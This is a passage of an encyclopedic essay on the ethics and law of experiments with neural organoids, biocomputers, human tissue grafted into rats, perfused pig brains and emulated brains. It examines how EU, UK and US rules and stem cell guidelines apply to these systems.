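# Ethical limits on experiments with living neural tissue and emulated brains

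## What is being experimented on?

Research ethics consists of the rules and review procedures that govern which experiments scientists may do, and on what terms. It developed around whole animals, human participants and donated human tissue. Neuroscientists now also study things that fit none of these categories well. They grow human brain tissue from stem cells, graft it into rats, keep the brains of slaughtered pigs partly working, connect living neurons to computers, and build software from the wiring diagram of an insect's brain.

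A rat with a graft can plainly suffer. It is uncertain whether the other systems can feel anything. *Neural organoids*, a report by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, describes a broad scientific consensus that today's lab-grown tissue cannot feel. But the tissue is becoming more complex, which has made the question of limits more pressing.

### The systems, in order of distance from an intact animal

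An animal with a graft of human neural tissue is still mostly an ordinary animal. *Maturation and circuit integration of transplanted human cortical organoids* (Revah, Gore and colleagues, 2022) describes one way to make such a graft. The researchers grew tissue resembling human cortex, the outer layer of the brain, from stem cells for one to two months, then placed it in the touch-sensing area of the brains of three- to seven-day-old rats from an immunodeficient strain. Over three months the grafts grew ninefold in volume, and human neurons in them responded when the researchers moved the rats' whiskers. Most work of this kind uses rodents, though the Nuffield Council on Bioethics notes at least one study in non-human primates.

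Some experiments use a brain that has been removed from the body and that a machine keeps partly working after death. Nenad Sestan's group at Yale University collected pig brains that a pork processing plant would otherwise have discarded, and pumped a blood substitute through their main arteries at body temperature. The group started the system, BrainEx, four hours after death and maintained circulation and some cell functions for up to six hours, according to *Evaluating the translational value of postmortem brain reperfusion technology*. The US National Institutes of Health, which helped fund the work, reported in a news release (NIH, 2019) that the researchers saw activity at synapses, the junctions between neurons, but no brain-wide electrical activity of the kind that would indicate awareness. A start-up, Bexorg, now uses the method on donated human brains to test drugs. According to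 Polytechnique Insights' *Neither alive nor dead*, the company currently keeps the brains going for 24 hours and aims to reach two weeks.

A *neural organoid* is a small three-dimensional tissue, grown from stem cells rather than taken from an animal's brain, that reproduces some features of a developing brain region. Researchers often begin with skin or blood cells from an adult donor and reprogram them into stem cells, which can turn into many other types of cell. They let these gather into a small sphere, embed it in a sticky supporting substance and, in many protocols, feed it a timed mix of molecules and nutrients over weeks or months (*As Brain Organoid Science Grows More Complex, So Do the Questions*, Undark magazine). The cells mostly arrange themselves. Growth stops at about four millimetres, because an organoid has no blood vessels and the cells at its centre starve. *Toward Global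 Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026), the report of the 2025 Asilomar Conference, an international meeting of scientists, ethicists and lawyers in California, puts today's larger organoids at one to two million neurons, comparable to a bee brain. Most organoids resemble the brain of a fetus a few months after conception.

Researchers can also join two or more organoids into an *assembloid*, in which the organoids form working connections. Most assembloids combine two to four kinds of organoid. One linked tissue modelling the cortex, the spinal cord and skeletal muscle, and stimulating the cortical part made the muscle twitch.

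A *biocomputer* is a device that uses living neurons on electrodes to process information. The neurons may lie in a flat layer or form an organoid. In a *closed loop*, the electrodes pick up the neurons' firing, a computer turns it into a change in a real or virtual environment, and the electrodes feed the result back to the neurons as stimulation. The tissue's activity therefore affects what reaches it next, unlike that of an organoid in a dish. Performance is still modest. In one experiment that the Nuffield Council on Bioethics describes, a robot scanned Braille letters and the researchers delivered each letter to an organoid as a pattern of electrical pulses. A machine-learning program could then identify the letter from a single organoid's response about 61% of the time. The company Cortical Labs already sells the hardware, at about 35,000 US dollars per device.

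The remaining systems contain no living cells. A *connectome* is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that join them. To make one, researchers cut a brain into very thin slices, photograph them with an electron microscope, use AI to trace each neuron from slice to slice, and correct the tracing by hand. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) announced a map of the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly with over 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, the largest so far by number of neurons. *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*, from the MRC LMB, a Cambridge laboratory that took part, reports that the reconstruction took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour.

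Such a map is static. A *connectome model* is a simulation that takes its wiring from a connectome. Its builders either assume the neurons' dynamics, meaning when and how strongly each one fires, or fit them to data. They can also connect the model to a simulated body, so that its output moves virtual legs and its input comes from virtual senses. How closely the model resembles the fly depends heavily on the dynamics they supplied.

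A *brain emulation* would go further by reproducing the working of a particular brain in software, closely enough to behave as that brain would. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, describes the project as copying the function of biological nervous systems into software. Emulation remains hypothetical for animals with complex brains. A human brain has nearly 90 billion neurons, more than 500,000 times as many as the fly map, and Januszewski and Jain consider even mapping it not yet possible.

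### What a neuron count leaves out

A large organoid has somewhere between six and twelve times as many neurons as a fruit fly, but it does not find food, court or fight as the fly does. A single organoid can also contain more neurons than a honeybee's whole brain, as Zimmer (2025) reported in the New York Times. The 2025 Asilomar Conference report observes that scientists increasingly regard honeybees as potentially sentient, and concludes that researchers should monitor organoids as they grow. That seems right. The possibility that honeybees feel means that small size alone does not rule out feeling in an organoid, although it does not show that an organoid of the same size is able to feel.

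The count doesn't show how the cells are arranged. Current organoids lack connections between the cortex and the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. Many researchers think these connections are essential for consciousness in mammals. An untransplanted organoid also has no sense organs, no muscles and no body whose internal state it must regulate. Hank Greely, a law professor at Stanford University who works with organoid researchers, told the magazine Undark that organoids lack the right architecture to count as brains.

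Two of the systems above also show the limits of counting neurons. The perfused pig brain had the anatomy of a large mammal's brain and vastly more neurons than any organoid, but it showed no coordinated activity. In the rat experiment, Revah and colleagues found that grafted human neurons had about six times the total dendrite length of neurons of the same age that had stayed in the dish. Dendrites are the branches through which a neuron receives its input, so equal numbers of neurons can have very different amounts of wiring. Neuron counts are even less informative in software, because a simulated "neuron" may be a detailed model of a cell or a single line of arithmetic.

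### Research material and research subjects

A laboratory that studies a sample of someone's skin needs the donor's consent and should use the sample only in ways the consent allows. It owes these duties to the donor, not to the skin. The skin is *research material*, which means that any limits on its use exist for the sake of the donor, other people or the public. A *research subject* is something that an experiment can wrong, such as a mouse in a cage. Cells taken from the same mouse and kept in a dish are research material.

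Scientists began by treating most of the systems described above as material rather than as experimental subjects. They handle organoids as cell cultures, Sestan's group took its pig brains from food industry waste, and a connectome model is a computer program. The rat with a human graft is an exception, since it was a subject before the operation and remains one afterward.

Two concepts decide whether something ought to move from one category to the other. One is *sentience*, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure or pain. Some philosophers use the word more widely, for the capacity to have any experience at all. On either definition, sentience means more than responding to a stimulus. Organoids joined to retinal tissue respond to light, but that alone doesn't make them sentient. The distinction matters because scientists have already disagreed over the word's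 use. Some described the behaviour of a flat culture of neurons in an early biocomputer as sentient and intelligent. Others objected that nothing supported those terms, as the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Neural organoids in research* recounts.

*Moral status* means being owed consideration for one's own sake, not only for the sake of others. A museum protects a painting because people value it, whereas a person should refrain from kicking a dog for the dog's sake. Sentience is the most common ground for moral status, since a being that can suffer has something at stake in how others treat it, but it may not be the only one. Some writers on animal ethics hold that an animal has an integrity, a wholeness proper to its species, that an experimenter can violate without causing pain. People can also object to an experiment for reasons unrelated to the moral status of the tissue. In an American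 study of public attitudes that the Nuffield Council on Bioethics cites, some participants felt that a metaphysical connection persisted between donors and the organoids grown from their cells. A regulator might take that feeling seriously, but it is a reason to respect the donor rather than the organoid.

Experiments on subjects with moral status are not automatically forbidden. Laboratories use mice every day while accepting that mice matter morally, and the rules for that work are the obvious starting point for experiments on anything else that might come to matter.

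### The rules for an ordinary mouse experiment

Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether a new drug limits brain damage after a stroke. The researchers plan to anaesthetise mice, briefly block an artery to the brain, and give half the mice the drug and the rest a dummy injection. They will test how well the mice walk over the following week, then kill them and measure the damage.

Before the work begins, an animal research committee reviews the plan. This is the body that examines animal experiments at an institution; in the United States it bears the name Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee, or IACUC. The committee will expect the researchers to have applied the *3Rs*, which William Russell and Rex Burch set out in 1959 as the rules of humane animal experimentation:

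- *Replacement* means using something other than a live animal wherever that can answer the question. If the laboratory has twenty candidate drugs, it might test them all on organoids and take only the best two to mice.
- *Reduction* means using the smallest number of animals that will still give a reliable answer. The researchers calculate the group size in advance, and they may scan the same mouse several times instead of killing a fresh group at each stage.
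- *Refinement* means lessening the harm to each animal that they do use. Here it would include pain relief after surgery, soft food within easy reach, and a rule that the staff will kill any mouse whose condition falls below a fixed point.

Even after all this, every animal in the study still faces surgery, a week of disability and an early death. In a *harm–benefit analysis*, the reviewers weigh that expected harm against the expected benefit, which depends on how much a successful drug would help patients and how likely this experiment is to bring one closer. Harm and benefit have no common unit, so the weighing is a matter of judgement, but it still rules out some studies. For example, a study too small to detect the drug's effect offers almost no benefit, so even mild harm to the mice would be hard to defend.

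This calculation includes no harm to the organoids from the screening stage, which is correct as long as they cannot feel.

### Why better models raise the problem

Governments and funders want organoids to replace more animal experiments. The US Food and Drug Administration announced in April 2025 that it would promote organoids as an alternative to animals in drug safety tests, and the National Institutes of Health later committed 87 million dollars to a centre that will standardise organoid research. One motive is to spare animals, but human tissue may also give better evidence. Drugs for brain conditions often look promising in animals and then fail in people, partly because the brains differ. Human tissue also lets researchers study stages of brain development that they could not ethically or practically observe in a living person. A good enough emulation would in principle offer similar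 advantages, since researchers could repeat a trial without using another animal.

Replacement removes harm only if the substitute cannot be harmed. A crude model meets this condition, but experiments on it may teach us little about a real brain. As a model reproduces more of what a brain does, its results become more useful, and the case for treating it as mere material weakens. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics expects difficult trade-offs between the benefits of the research and how complex such models should be allowed to become. Sandberg finds the moral status of emulated animals uncertain for a related reason.

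The conflict is sharper in some experiments than in others. Researchers who used organoids to study how the Zika virus stunts the fetal brain needed tissue that grows like fetal tissue, but awareness would not have helped them. The BrainEx team could study cells and blood vessels in a brain without coordinated electrical activity, and National Geographic's *Pig brains partially revived hours after death* describes the lack of such activity as part of the design. When scientists can separate the useful features from the troubling ones, they can get most of the benefit with little moral risk.

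In 2025, researchers joined four organoids, modelling sensory nerve cells, the spinal cord, the thalamus and the cortex, into an assembloid to study how signals about touch and pain travel from the body to the brain. There is no evidence so far that the assembloid feels pain. A version that reproduced more of the brain's response to these signals would be a better test for painkillers, but it would also be harder to leave out of the harm–benefit analysis.

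## Which experiments do today's rules cover?

An animal law or research ethics policy defines what it protects. If an experiment involves nothing that fits the definition, that rule does not require anyone to weigh the harm or approve the work. Animal laws protect certain animals from suffering in experiments. Human research and tissue laws protect people, including the donors whose cells scientists grow into organoids.

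### Animal law: live animals of certain kinds

The European Union's Directive 2010/63 covers live non-human vertebrates (mammals, birds, reptiles, amphibians and fish) and cephalopods, such as octopus and squid. It also covers their larvae once they can feed themselves, and mammal fetuses from the last third of their normal development. A mouse pregnancy lasts about twenty days, so a mouse fetus is covered from roughly a week before birth. Younger fetuses are covered if the researchers will let them live past that point and the experiment is likely to make them suffer afterward.

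Lawmakers considered suffering when they drew these boundaries. According to a summary from the European Parliament, the rules cover late fetuses and cephalopods because of scientific evidence that late fetuses run an increased risk of pain and distress and that cephalopods can experience both.

Researchers need authorisation for a "procedure", which means any use of such an animal that may cause pain, suffering, distress or lasting harm at least equal to that of a skilfully inserted needle. The Directive still covers an experiment when pain relief works. The reviewers classify each procedure's severity as "mild", "moderate", "severe" or "non-recovery". In a non-recovery procedure, the animal is under general anaesthesia throughout and never wakes. The stroke study in mice described earlier would probably count as moderate or severe, depending on how badly the strokes disabled the animals.

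EU member states must also prohibit procedures that involve severe pain, suffering or distress if it is likely to last and cannot be relieved. A government may provisionally allow an exception for exceptional scientific reasons, but must then justify it to the European Commission. This limit matters for later arguments about organoids and emulations because it normally rules out some suffering whatever the expected benefit, which shows that animal research ethics is not purely a matter of weighing harms against benefits.

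The United Kingdom's Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 has nearly the same scope and the same needle threshold. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics reports that the establishment, the researcher and the project each need a licence, and that a local Animal Welfare and Ethical Review Body examines the project before the government licenses it. Ministers can add more invertebrates to the Act by order, without a new statute, as they did with the common octopus in 1993.

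The 1986 Act does not cover every animal that British law recognises as sentient. The Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 recognises crabs, lobsters and other decapod crustaceans as sentient, and a committee can review how government policy affects them. But the 1986 Act still covers only vertebrates and cephalopods, so a scientist can experiment on a crab without a licence.

The United States has two main federal rules on animal experiments, and only one covers mice bred for research. The Animal Welfare Act covers dogs, cats, monkeys, guinea pigs, hamsters, rabbits and other warm-blooded animals that the Secretary of Agriculture designates. In 2002 Congress excluded birds, rats and mice bred for research from the Act's definition of an animal, although rats and mice make up the great majority of laboratory mammals. The Public Health Service Policy covers many of these excluded animals because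 it applies to any live vertebrate, but it binds only institutions that receive money from the Public Health Service, mainly through the National Institutes of Health. Neither rule covers invertebrates, including octopuses.

As a result, oversight of the same stroke study can depend on where it is done and who funds it. At a university with a federal health grant, an animal research committee must approve the study. At a private company that works only with mice and takes no federal money, no federal law requires a committee to review it, although many companies set one up voluntarily.

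### What happens when the cells leave the animal

All these rules protect live animals, so they don't cover living neurons in a dish. Laboratories usually take rat neurons for culture from fetuses about eighteen days into a pregnancy of roughly twenty-two days, late enough for the European definition to include the fetuses. The Directive doesn't count killing an animal solely for its tissue as a procedure, but its rules on humane killing still apply. Once the neurons are in the dish, a researcher can shock them, drug them or connect them to a computer without approval under animal law.

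Growing organoids often relies on protected animals too, because many laboratories use Matrigel, a gel made from mouse tumours. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics cites an estimate of one mouse for every 6.3 millilitres of gel, enough for 64 to 192 organoids. British law protects the mice but not the human brain tissue grown in the gel.

### Human subjects: living and identifiable people

The main American rule for research on people is the Common Rule, which federal agencies apply to the research they conduct or fund. It defines a human subject as a "living individual" about whom an investigator either obtains information or biological samples by interacting with that person, for instance by taking a skin sample, or uses or generates "identifiable" private information or samples. Information and samples are identifiable if the investigator can readily work out whose they are.

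Suppose a hospital takes skin cells from a volunteer, and a laboratory in another city turns them into organoids. The hospital's work is human subjects research, so its institutional review board, the committee that reviews such research, must approve it. The laboratory receives the cells labeled with a code, and the hospital agrees never to release the volunteer's name, so the laboratory's work normally falls outside the rule, even if it keeps the organoids for years.

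If the laboratory knows the donor's name, its organoid project may need review. The board would then consider risks to the donor, such as a leak of genetic information, because the donor is the subject. It would not count possible pain in the organoid as a risk to the subject.

What counts as identifiable can also change. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics points out that an organoid can never be truly anonymous because it carries its donor's genome, although tracing the donor would be complex and costly. The Common Rule's coverage depends on whether an investigator can *readily* identify someone, and the rule requires agencies to re-examine the meaning of "identifiable" at least every four years. If genetic matching became easy enough, organoid laboratories could come under the rule without any change in the organoids.

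### Human tissue: the donation and the cell line

Parliament passed the Human Tissue Act 2004 after scandals in which British hospitals had kept organs without proper consent. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland, it governs the removal, storage and use of "relevant material", which means material from a human body that contains human cells. This includes skin samples, so researchers generally need the donor's consent, and the establishment that stores the sample for research usually needs a licence from the Human Tissue Authority.

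The Act excludes material created outside the body. When scientists reprogram the skin cells into a line of stem cells, they create new material in the laboratory, so the Authority has no power over the line or over an organoid grown from it. Donors may also be unable in practice to withdraw their consent, because others may already have turned their cells into cell lines and products. Consent forms usually cover a broad range of future research. Whether that is enough for uses such as biocomputing is a separate question, discussed below.

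Britain's fertility regulator controls research on embryos, but its authority ends once scientists have taken an embryo apart and established a stem cell line. The steering committee of the UK Stem Cell Bank then reviews projects that use these lines, under a code that researchers follow voluntarily. Scientists don't have to deposit lines made from adult skin or blood in the bank.

Germany is an even clearer example of tissue rules that depend on the origin of the cells. Researchers there may use embryonic stem cells only from imported lines created before 1 May 2007, and the Robert Koch Institute, a federal public health body, must evaluate each project. These restrictions do not apply to stem cells reprogrammed from an adult's skin. Two German laboratories could therefore grow practically identical organoids, with the same number of neurons and the same electrical activity, and only the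 one that started from embryonic cells would need the Institute's approval. The rules differ because many people object to the destruction of embryos, which is unrelated to what the organoid might feel.

The Nuffield Council finds that in Britain, universities' ethics committees, biobanks and funders are largely responsible for reviewing research that the statutes don't cover. It says these bodies have little specific guidance and may reach inconsistent decisions.

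### The stem cell guidelines

The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), the field's main scientific society, publishes the guidelines that come closest to addressing organoids directly. They aren't law, though funders and journals can require researchers to follow them. The 2021 edition sorts research by how much specialised review it needs:

| Category | Treatment | Examples |
|---|---|---|
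| 1A | Exempt from specialised review once existing laboratory committees have assessed it | Most work on stem cell lines in culture; most organoids, including neural organoids |
| 1B | Researchers report it to the specialised review body, which normally takes no further action | Some research on making eggs and sperm from stem cells, without fertilisation |
| 2 | Needs approval from the specialised review body | Research on human embryos |
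| 3 | Not allowed, either for now or in principle | Pregnancies from edited embryos; human reproductive cloning |

Neural organoids kept in a dish fall into category 1A. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics quotes the society's reasoning that there is no evidence at present of "consciousness or pain perception", but that researchers should be aware of issues that may arise as organoids mature for longer or as scientists join several together. The guidelines give no measurable threshold for this warning, so a laboratory that has kept an organoid for two years, or joined four together, cannot tell from the text whether its work has left category 1A.

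The 2025 update did not change this. It dealt with embryo models, which scientists grow from stem cells to imitate an early embryo. The society now wants every three-dimensional model of this kind to have a clear scientific purpose, a defined endpoint and suitable oversight, and it forbids growing one to the point where it might be viable. So a model of a two-week-old embryo, which has no neurons, gets closer scrutiny than an organoid with two million neurons. This difference fits a concern about creating a human being better than a concern about suffering.

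### Five cases

The table shows how each rule applies to five experiments. The "game-playing chip" is a biocomputer whose electrodes connect an organoid to a simple video game in a closed loop. The mouse emulation is hypothetical.

| Rule | Rat neuron culture | Human neural organoid | Organoid on a game-playing chip | Fly connectome model | Mouse emulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Directive 2010/63 | No: cells, not a live animal. The source rats count until death | No: human tissue, not an animal | No, for the same reason | No: software, and the fly is an invertebrate | No: software, not a live animal |
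| UK Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act | No, but the source rats count | No | No | No | No |
| US Animal Welfare Act | No: excludes even the whole rat, if bred for research | No | No | No | No: excludes even the real mouse, if bred for research |
| US Public Health Service Policy | No, but the source rats count with federal health funding | No | No | No | No |
| US Common Rule | No: not human | Only if the donor is living and identifiable, with federal involvement | As for any human organoid | No | No |
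| UK Human Tissue Act | No: not human | Covers the donated cells, not the organoid | Covers the donated cells, not the organoid | No | No |
| ISSCR guidelines | Outside their scope | Category 1A | Category 1A; no separate category for closed loops | Outside their scope | Outside their scope |

The rat culture isn't covered because it isn't an animal. The Animal Welfare Act's definition includes animals "live or dead", but a layer of neurons isn't a rat in either condition. Deleting the word "live" from the other laws would therefore do little to bring the culture under them. In Europe, a human organoid is excluded for a second reason, because the Directive covers only non-human animals.

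The word "live" is a stronger reason to exclude the mouse emulation. It would be hard to persuade a court that a perfect emulation is a mouse in every respect that matters, even if it behaved like one, recoiled from simulated injury and learned to avoid it. In Britain an unlicensed procedure is a crime, and courts are reluctant to stretch criminal statutes. The 1986 Act also defines the end of an animal's life by its circulation and brain, in terms that make no sense for a program. Building the emulation would probably require killing and scanning at least one real mouse, and animal law would cover that mouse but not the ten thousand runs of the program that followed.

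The 1986 Act does not cover the fly model, because fruit flies are not a protected species and the model is a computer program, not a living animal. British ministers have the power to add invertebrates such as fruit flies to the Act, but doing so would protect the flies that scientists kill to make the maps, not the model.

Whether the Common Rule covers research on human organoids depends on the words "individual" and "identifiable". An organoid is living human tissue, but nobody currently treats it as an individual about whom an investigator gathers information. Only the donor could count as the human subject, and labeling the tube with a code is usually enough to make the donor not identifiable under the rule. Connecting the organoid to a game gives the tissue feedback but doesn't change any entry in the organoid's column of the table.

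None of the tests depends on whether the tissue or emulated brain can feel. If scientists proved that an organoid was in pain, every legal entry in its column would stay the same. Evidence about sentience influenced lawmakers when they wrote the lists of protected animals, but an official applying a list only has to check the species, the stage of development and whether the animal is alive. This is sensible for ordinary animals, because a committee can review a study on mice without first settling the philosophy of mind. It works badly for a new kind of subject that the lawmakers didn't consider.

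### A worked case: the Bristol Braille study

The Braille study mentioned earlier shows how these rules apply to actual research. Liu, Philamore and Ward-Cherrier published *Encoding tactile stimuli for Braille recognition with organoids* in *Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence* on 16 October 2026. They worked from the University of Bristol with organoids belonging to FinalSpark, a company that keeps human brain tissue on electrodes and lets researchers use it over the internet. The organoids modelled the front part of the developing brain, and each was about half a millimetre across. The company can keep them active for up to about a hundred days.

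The team fixed a touch sensor to a robot arm and slid it across a printed board with the 26 Braille letters. Ten passes per letter at each of five pressing depths gave 1,300 recordings. Software divided the sensor's surface into eight regions, one for each electrode under an organoid, and translated the touch in each region into electrical pulses. Stronger contact produced more pulses. The length, delay and strength of the pulses encoded how long the contact lasted, when it peaked and how much it varied.

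The researchers then counted the spikes, the brief electrical signals of firing neurons, that each electrode picked up over the next half second. This gave a list of eight numbers for an organoid's response to each letter. They trained a support vector machine, a machine-learning program that finds boundaries between groups of data, to identify from these lists which letter the robot had touched. The program was right 61% of the time with one organoid's responses and 83% with the responses of three together, compared with less than 4% for guessing.

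In the most informative test, the team left out the tissue and gave the same kind of program a description of the pulses themselves. It identified 82% of the letters, so the pulses already contained nearly everything needed to tell the letters apart. Sending the pulses through a single organoid lost much of that information, and combining three organoids recovered it. The preprint that Liu, Philamore and Ward-Cherrier (2025) released under the same title omits this comparison, and without it a reader could easily credit the organoids with the whole achievement.

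Liu and colleagues argue that the organoids still made the system more resistant to errors. When they corrupted part of the data in four different ways, the three-organoid system scored 68% to 83%, against 55% to 67% for the program without tissue. But they corrupted the organoids' recorded responses, after the tissue had reacted to undamaged pulses, so the test shows the value of having three overlapping sets of recordings. It doesn't show that living tissue can clean up a damaged signal. They also didn't compare the organoids with three non-living systems that respond in slightly different ways.

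It also trained only the program and gave the organoids no feedback on whether the program had identified the right letter. In *Computers Made of Human Brain Tissue Identify Braille Letters In Breakthrough* (Ferreira, 2026), Tianyi Liu, who led the work, says she wanted to see whether real neural networks could take part in processing a robot's sense of touch. She says the aim was never to prove that organoids could read or understand Braille.

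According to IBTimes UK's *Scientists Use Living Human Brain Cells To Decode Braille at 83% Accuracy*, the paper states that the team obtained the organoid material commercially from FinalSpark and needed no new ethical approval because the material already existed. This fits the rules above. Human organoids aren't animals under the 1986 Act, and the Human Tissue Act would not have covered them even if they had been in Bristol. The ISSCR guidelines put work of this kind in category 1A.

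The lack of review seems unlikely to have done any harm here. According to Ferreira, each organoid had about 10,000 neurons, less than a tenth of the number in the fruit fly map, and there is no evidence that such tissue feels anything. A committee that applied the 3Rs might have asked whether a program could do the same job without tissue. The 82% result suggests that it could if the purpose is to recognise letters, but nothing can replace the organoids if the purpose is to learn how they respond to complex signals.

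The reason for needing no approval, that the material already exists, is more troubling than the experiment. It is a fair point about the donor, who doesn't have to give another sample, provided that the original consent was broad enough. But it has no bearing on what the researchers do to the tissue, and it would apply equally to an organoid a thousand times larger that received feedback for months. A mouse bought from a breeder already exists too, but in Britain a laboratory still needs a licence for what it plans to do to her.

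## What about tissue put into animals and brains kept active after death?

European and British animal law covers a rat that carries human brain tissue, because the rat is alive and belongs to a protected group. It doesn't normally cover a pig's brain that a machine keeps partly working after slaughter. A committee that reviews the transplant assumes that the rat can feel and understand only what rats usually can, but the human tissue could change that. Leaving the pig's brain unreviewed makes sense only if a dead animal's brain will not start working again, and the experiment could make it do so.

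### What the human neurons did in the rats

In the transplant experiment described earlier, Revah and colleagues chose newborn rats because the nerve fibres that bring touch signals into a rat's cortex are still growing in the first week of life, so they can grow into a graft as well. The team anaesthetised each pup, opened a small window in its skull and injected a whole organoid through a needle. Scans about two months later showed a graft in 81% of 72 animals. The rats' blood vessels had grown into the tissue, which eases the shortage of oxygen that limits an organoid's size in a dish.

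The grafted neurons fired together in bursts of about half a second, separated by about two seconds of silence. Organoids of the same age in a dish showed no such spontaneous activity. To test whether signals from the rat's senses reached the graft, the researchers gave the human neurons a light-sensitive protein, so they could identify a neuron as human if it fired promptly in response to blue light. When they moved the whiskers of three anaesthetised rats, about 54% of the neurons identified this way fired more often.

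The team also tested whether activity in the graft could affect the rat's behaviour. Nine rats had grafts that fired in response to blue light, and nine had grafts that did not. Each rat received five-second periods of blue or red light, in random order, through an optical fibre in the graft. Licking a spout earned water during blue light but nothing during red. On the first day, neither group distinguished between the colours. By day 15, eight of the nine rats with light-sensitive grafts had learned to lick during blue light, while none of the other nine had.

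The rats wanted water and learned to use the firing of the human neurons as a cue, much as they might have learned to use a sound. This shows that the rest of the rat's brain can use the graft's activity, but nothing in the result suggests that the graft wanted anything. When the researchers stimulated the grafts of trained rats, they also found signs of activity in several distant regions, including the periaqueductal grey, a part of the midbrain that helps to control pain and defensive behaviour.

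The team detected no problems with the rats' movement or memory and no abnormal brain waves, and 74% of the animals were alive a year after surgery, a rate it describes as high. But Dong and colleagues, in *Human cerebral organoids establish subcortical projections in the mouse brain after transplantation*, found that mice with human grafts reacted more fearfully to a sound they had learned to fear. *Brain Organoid Transplantation*, a systematic review, notes that the same mice moved around an open arena normally, and that Revah's rats showed no change in a fear test. It suggests that the results differed because Dong's team placed the grafts in the medial prefrontal cortex, which is involved in emotion, while Revah's used an area for touch. If that is right, a committee cannot assume that a graft is harmless in one part of the brain because it was harmless in another.

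### Why a committee might misjudge the harm

A committee reviewing the stroke study described earlier knows roughly what a mouse can feel, because scientists have studied mice for generations. Participants at the 2025 Asilomar Conference pointed out that animal research committees rely on this kind of knowledge to judge how much a procedure will hurt an animal. The committees treat a species' capacities as fixed, but a transplant might change them. If a graft made a rat more sensitive to pain, or better at anticipating it, a committee that relied on experience with ordinary rats would underestimate the harm. Participants also worried that human tissue might conflict with the animal's own circuits and cause confusion or distress.

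There is little evidence so far of a change on that scale. The grafts in Revah's rats lacked the layers of a normal cortex and some of the cells that inhibit other neurons, and the team says differences between the species prevent the tissue from accurately reproducing human circuits. The fear result in mice is a stronger version of an ordinary mouse response, not a new mental ability. But tests of movement and memory mainly detect damage, so a rat that had become more distressed by handling or confinement could still pass them.

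Later work has connected human tissue to other senses. *Organoid Brain‐Machine‐Interface Devices for Central Nervous System Repair*, a review, describes grafts in the visual cortex of adult mice in which many human neurons responded selectively to flashing lights and striped patterns. Studies in monkeys and other non-human primates are still preliminary, according to the Asilomar report. Insoo Hyun, a bioethicist at the Museum of Science in Boston, says in KIOS's *Brain organoids are helping researchers, but their use also creates unease* that people are again worried about giving animals human-like minds. Twenty years ago they feared that human stem cells would do this. The worry faded because those cells did badly in animal brains, but organoids can thrive there. Hyun's immediate concern is to protect the host animals from experiments that make them suffer.

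A committee also has a benefit to weigh. Revah and colleagues grew organoids from three people with Timothy syndrome, a severe genetic disease that affects brain development, and from three people without it. After transplantation into rats, the patients' neurons had abnormally branched dendrites. The team did not find this defect in patients' organoids that had stayed in the dish, so organoids alone could not have replaced the rats for this question.

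### Is it wrong to make an animal more human?

The Asilomar participants disagreed about "humanization". Some thought that giving an animal more human-like cognition would cross an important boundary. Others argued that an animal's capacities matter more than where they came from, and that making an animal cleverer might be neutral or even good if it caused no suffering.

If crossing a species boundary were wrong in itself, as the boundary view holds, it would be wrong to put pig heart valves into human patients or grow human tumours in mice for cancer research, and most people accept both practices. Someone who holds this view can plausibly reply that the brain is a special case. But the obvious reason to treat it as special is that it produces thought and feeling, so the objection is then about capacities rather than the species boundary.

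Another defense of the boundary is that a human graft might violate an animal's integrity, but this doesn't explain what is special about human cells. Some writers on animal ethics hold that an experimenter can violate an animal's integrity without hurting it. If so, a graft from another rat would also do this, as would the deliberate stroke in the mouse study. The idea may be a reason to do less to animals in general.

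A view based on capacities deals with these cases more easily. Rat tissue that doubled a rat's sensitivity to pain would be worse than human tissue that changed nothing. But the claim that enhancement might be harmless is doubtful in a laboratory. Suppose a graft gave a rat a better memory and a clearer sense of what was coming. The rat would still live in a cage, and the researchers would kill it at the end of the study. Confinement might become harder to bear, and if greater capacities bring greater moral status, the killing would need a stronger justification.

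The capacities view also implies that, if suffering is all that counts, there is nothing wrong with a graft that leaves an animal unable to suffer or to care about anything. Many people would find such an animal disturbing, even if they couldn't say who had been harmed. Their reaction is a good reason to doubt that only suffering matters, but it is an objection to diminishing animals, not to giving them human cells.

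The capacities view is therefore the better guide for a committee, once it is corrected to recognize that enhancement can be a harm. Public unease about animals that seem "part human" also deserves an answer. The Asilomar participants noted that this unease could arise even if a transplant left the animal's mind unchanged. In that case, it would be a reason to consult the public, but it would not add to the harm done to the rat.

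### Practical limits on transplants

Some participants suggested that certain transplant studies need a broader review than animal committees now give. Reviewers would consider whether the graft could change the animal's morally relevant capacities, how to assess its wellbeing, what signs of distress should end the experiment, and whether some species need special protection.

The simplest of these to adopt is a behavioural endpoint, a sign fixed in advance at which staff must stop the experiment. Committees already require endpoints such as severe weight loss, and for an animal with a graft they could add seizures, self-injury or a marked increase in fear. To recognise a change, researchers would have to compare the animals with others that had no graft. Adding a group with grafts from the host's own species would let them tell whether the human cells or the surgery had caused it.

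A committee can also approve the work in stages. The laboratory would graft tissue into a few animals, follow them for several months and report back before using more animals, larger grafts or a new part of the brain. In the experiment where mice became more fearful, this would have limited the number affected. However, a mild or uncommon harm can easily go unnoticed in a small group.

There are strong reasons for special caution with primates. A monkey starts with greater mental capacities than a rat, and its brain is larger, slower to develop and more like a human's, so human tissue might fit into it more fully. The tissue is probably more likely to change a monkey's capacities, and the harm would probably be greater if this went badly. A committee could reasonably refuse a primate study unless rodent work had shown no serious harm and could not answer the research question.

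Limits on breeding matter less for these experiments. The stem cell society's guidelines forbid researchers to breed animals whose human cells might form eggs or sperm. This rule matters when scientists add human stem cells to an animal embryo, because the cells can spread throughout the body. But cortical tissue in a rat's brain does not turn into eggs or sperm, so the rat's pups would be ordinary rats.

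### What recovered in the pig brains

The BrainEx study raises the opposite difficulty because it starts with an animal that everyone agrees has died. In *Restoration of brain circulation and cellular functions hours postmortem*, Vrselja, Daniele and colleagues (2019) used about 300 pig brains to develop and test a method of pumping a blood substitute through the brain. The results come from 32 brains that received the final version of the substitute for six hours, starting four hours after death. The pigs were six to eight months old. For comparison, the team pumped a simpler fluid through some brains, left others at room temperature for ten hours, and examined others about an hour after death.

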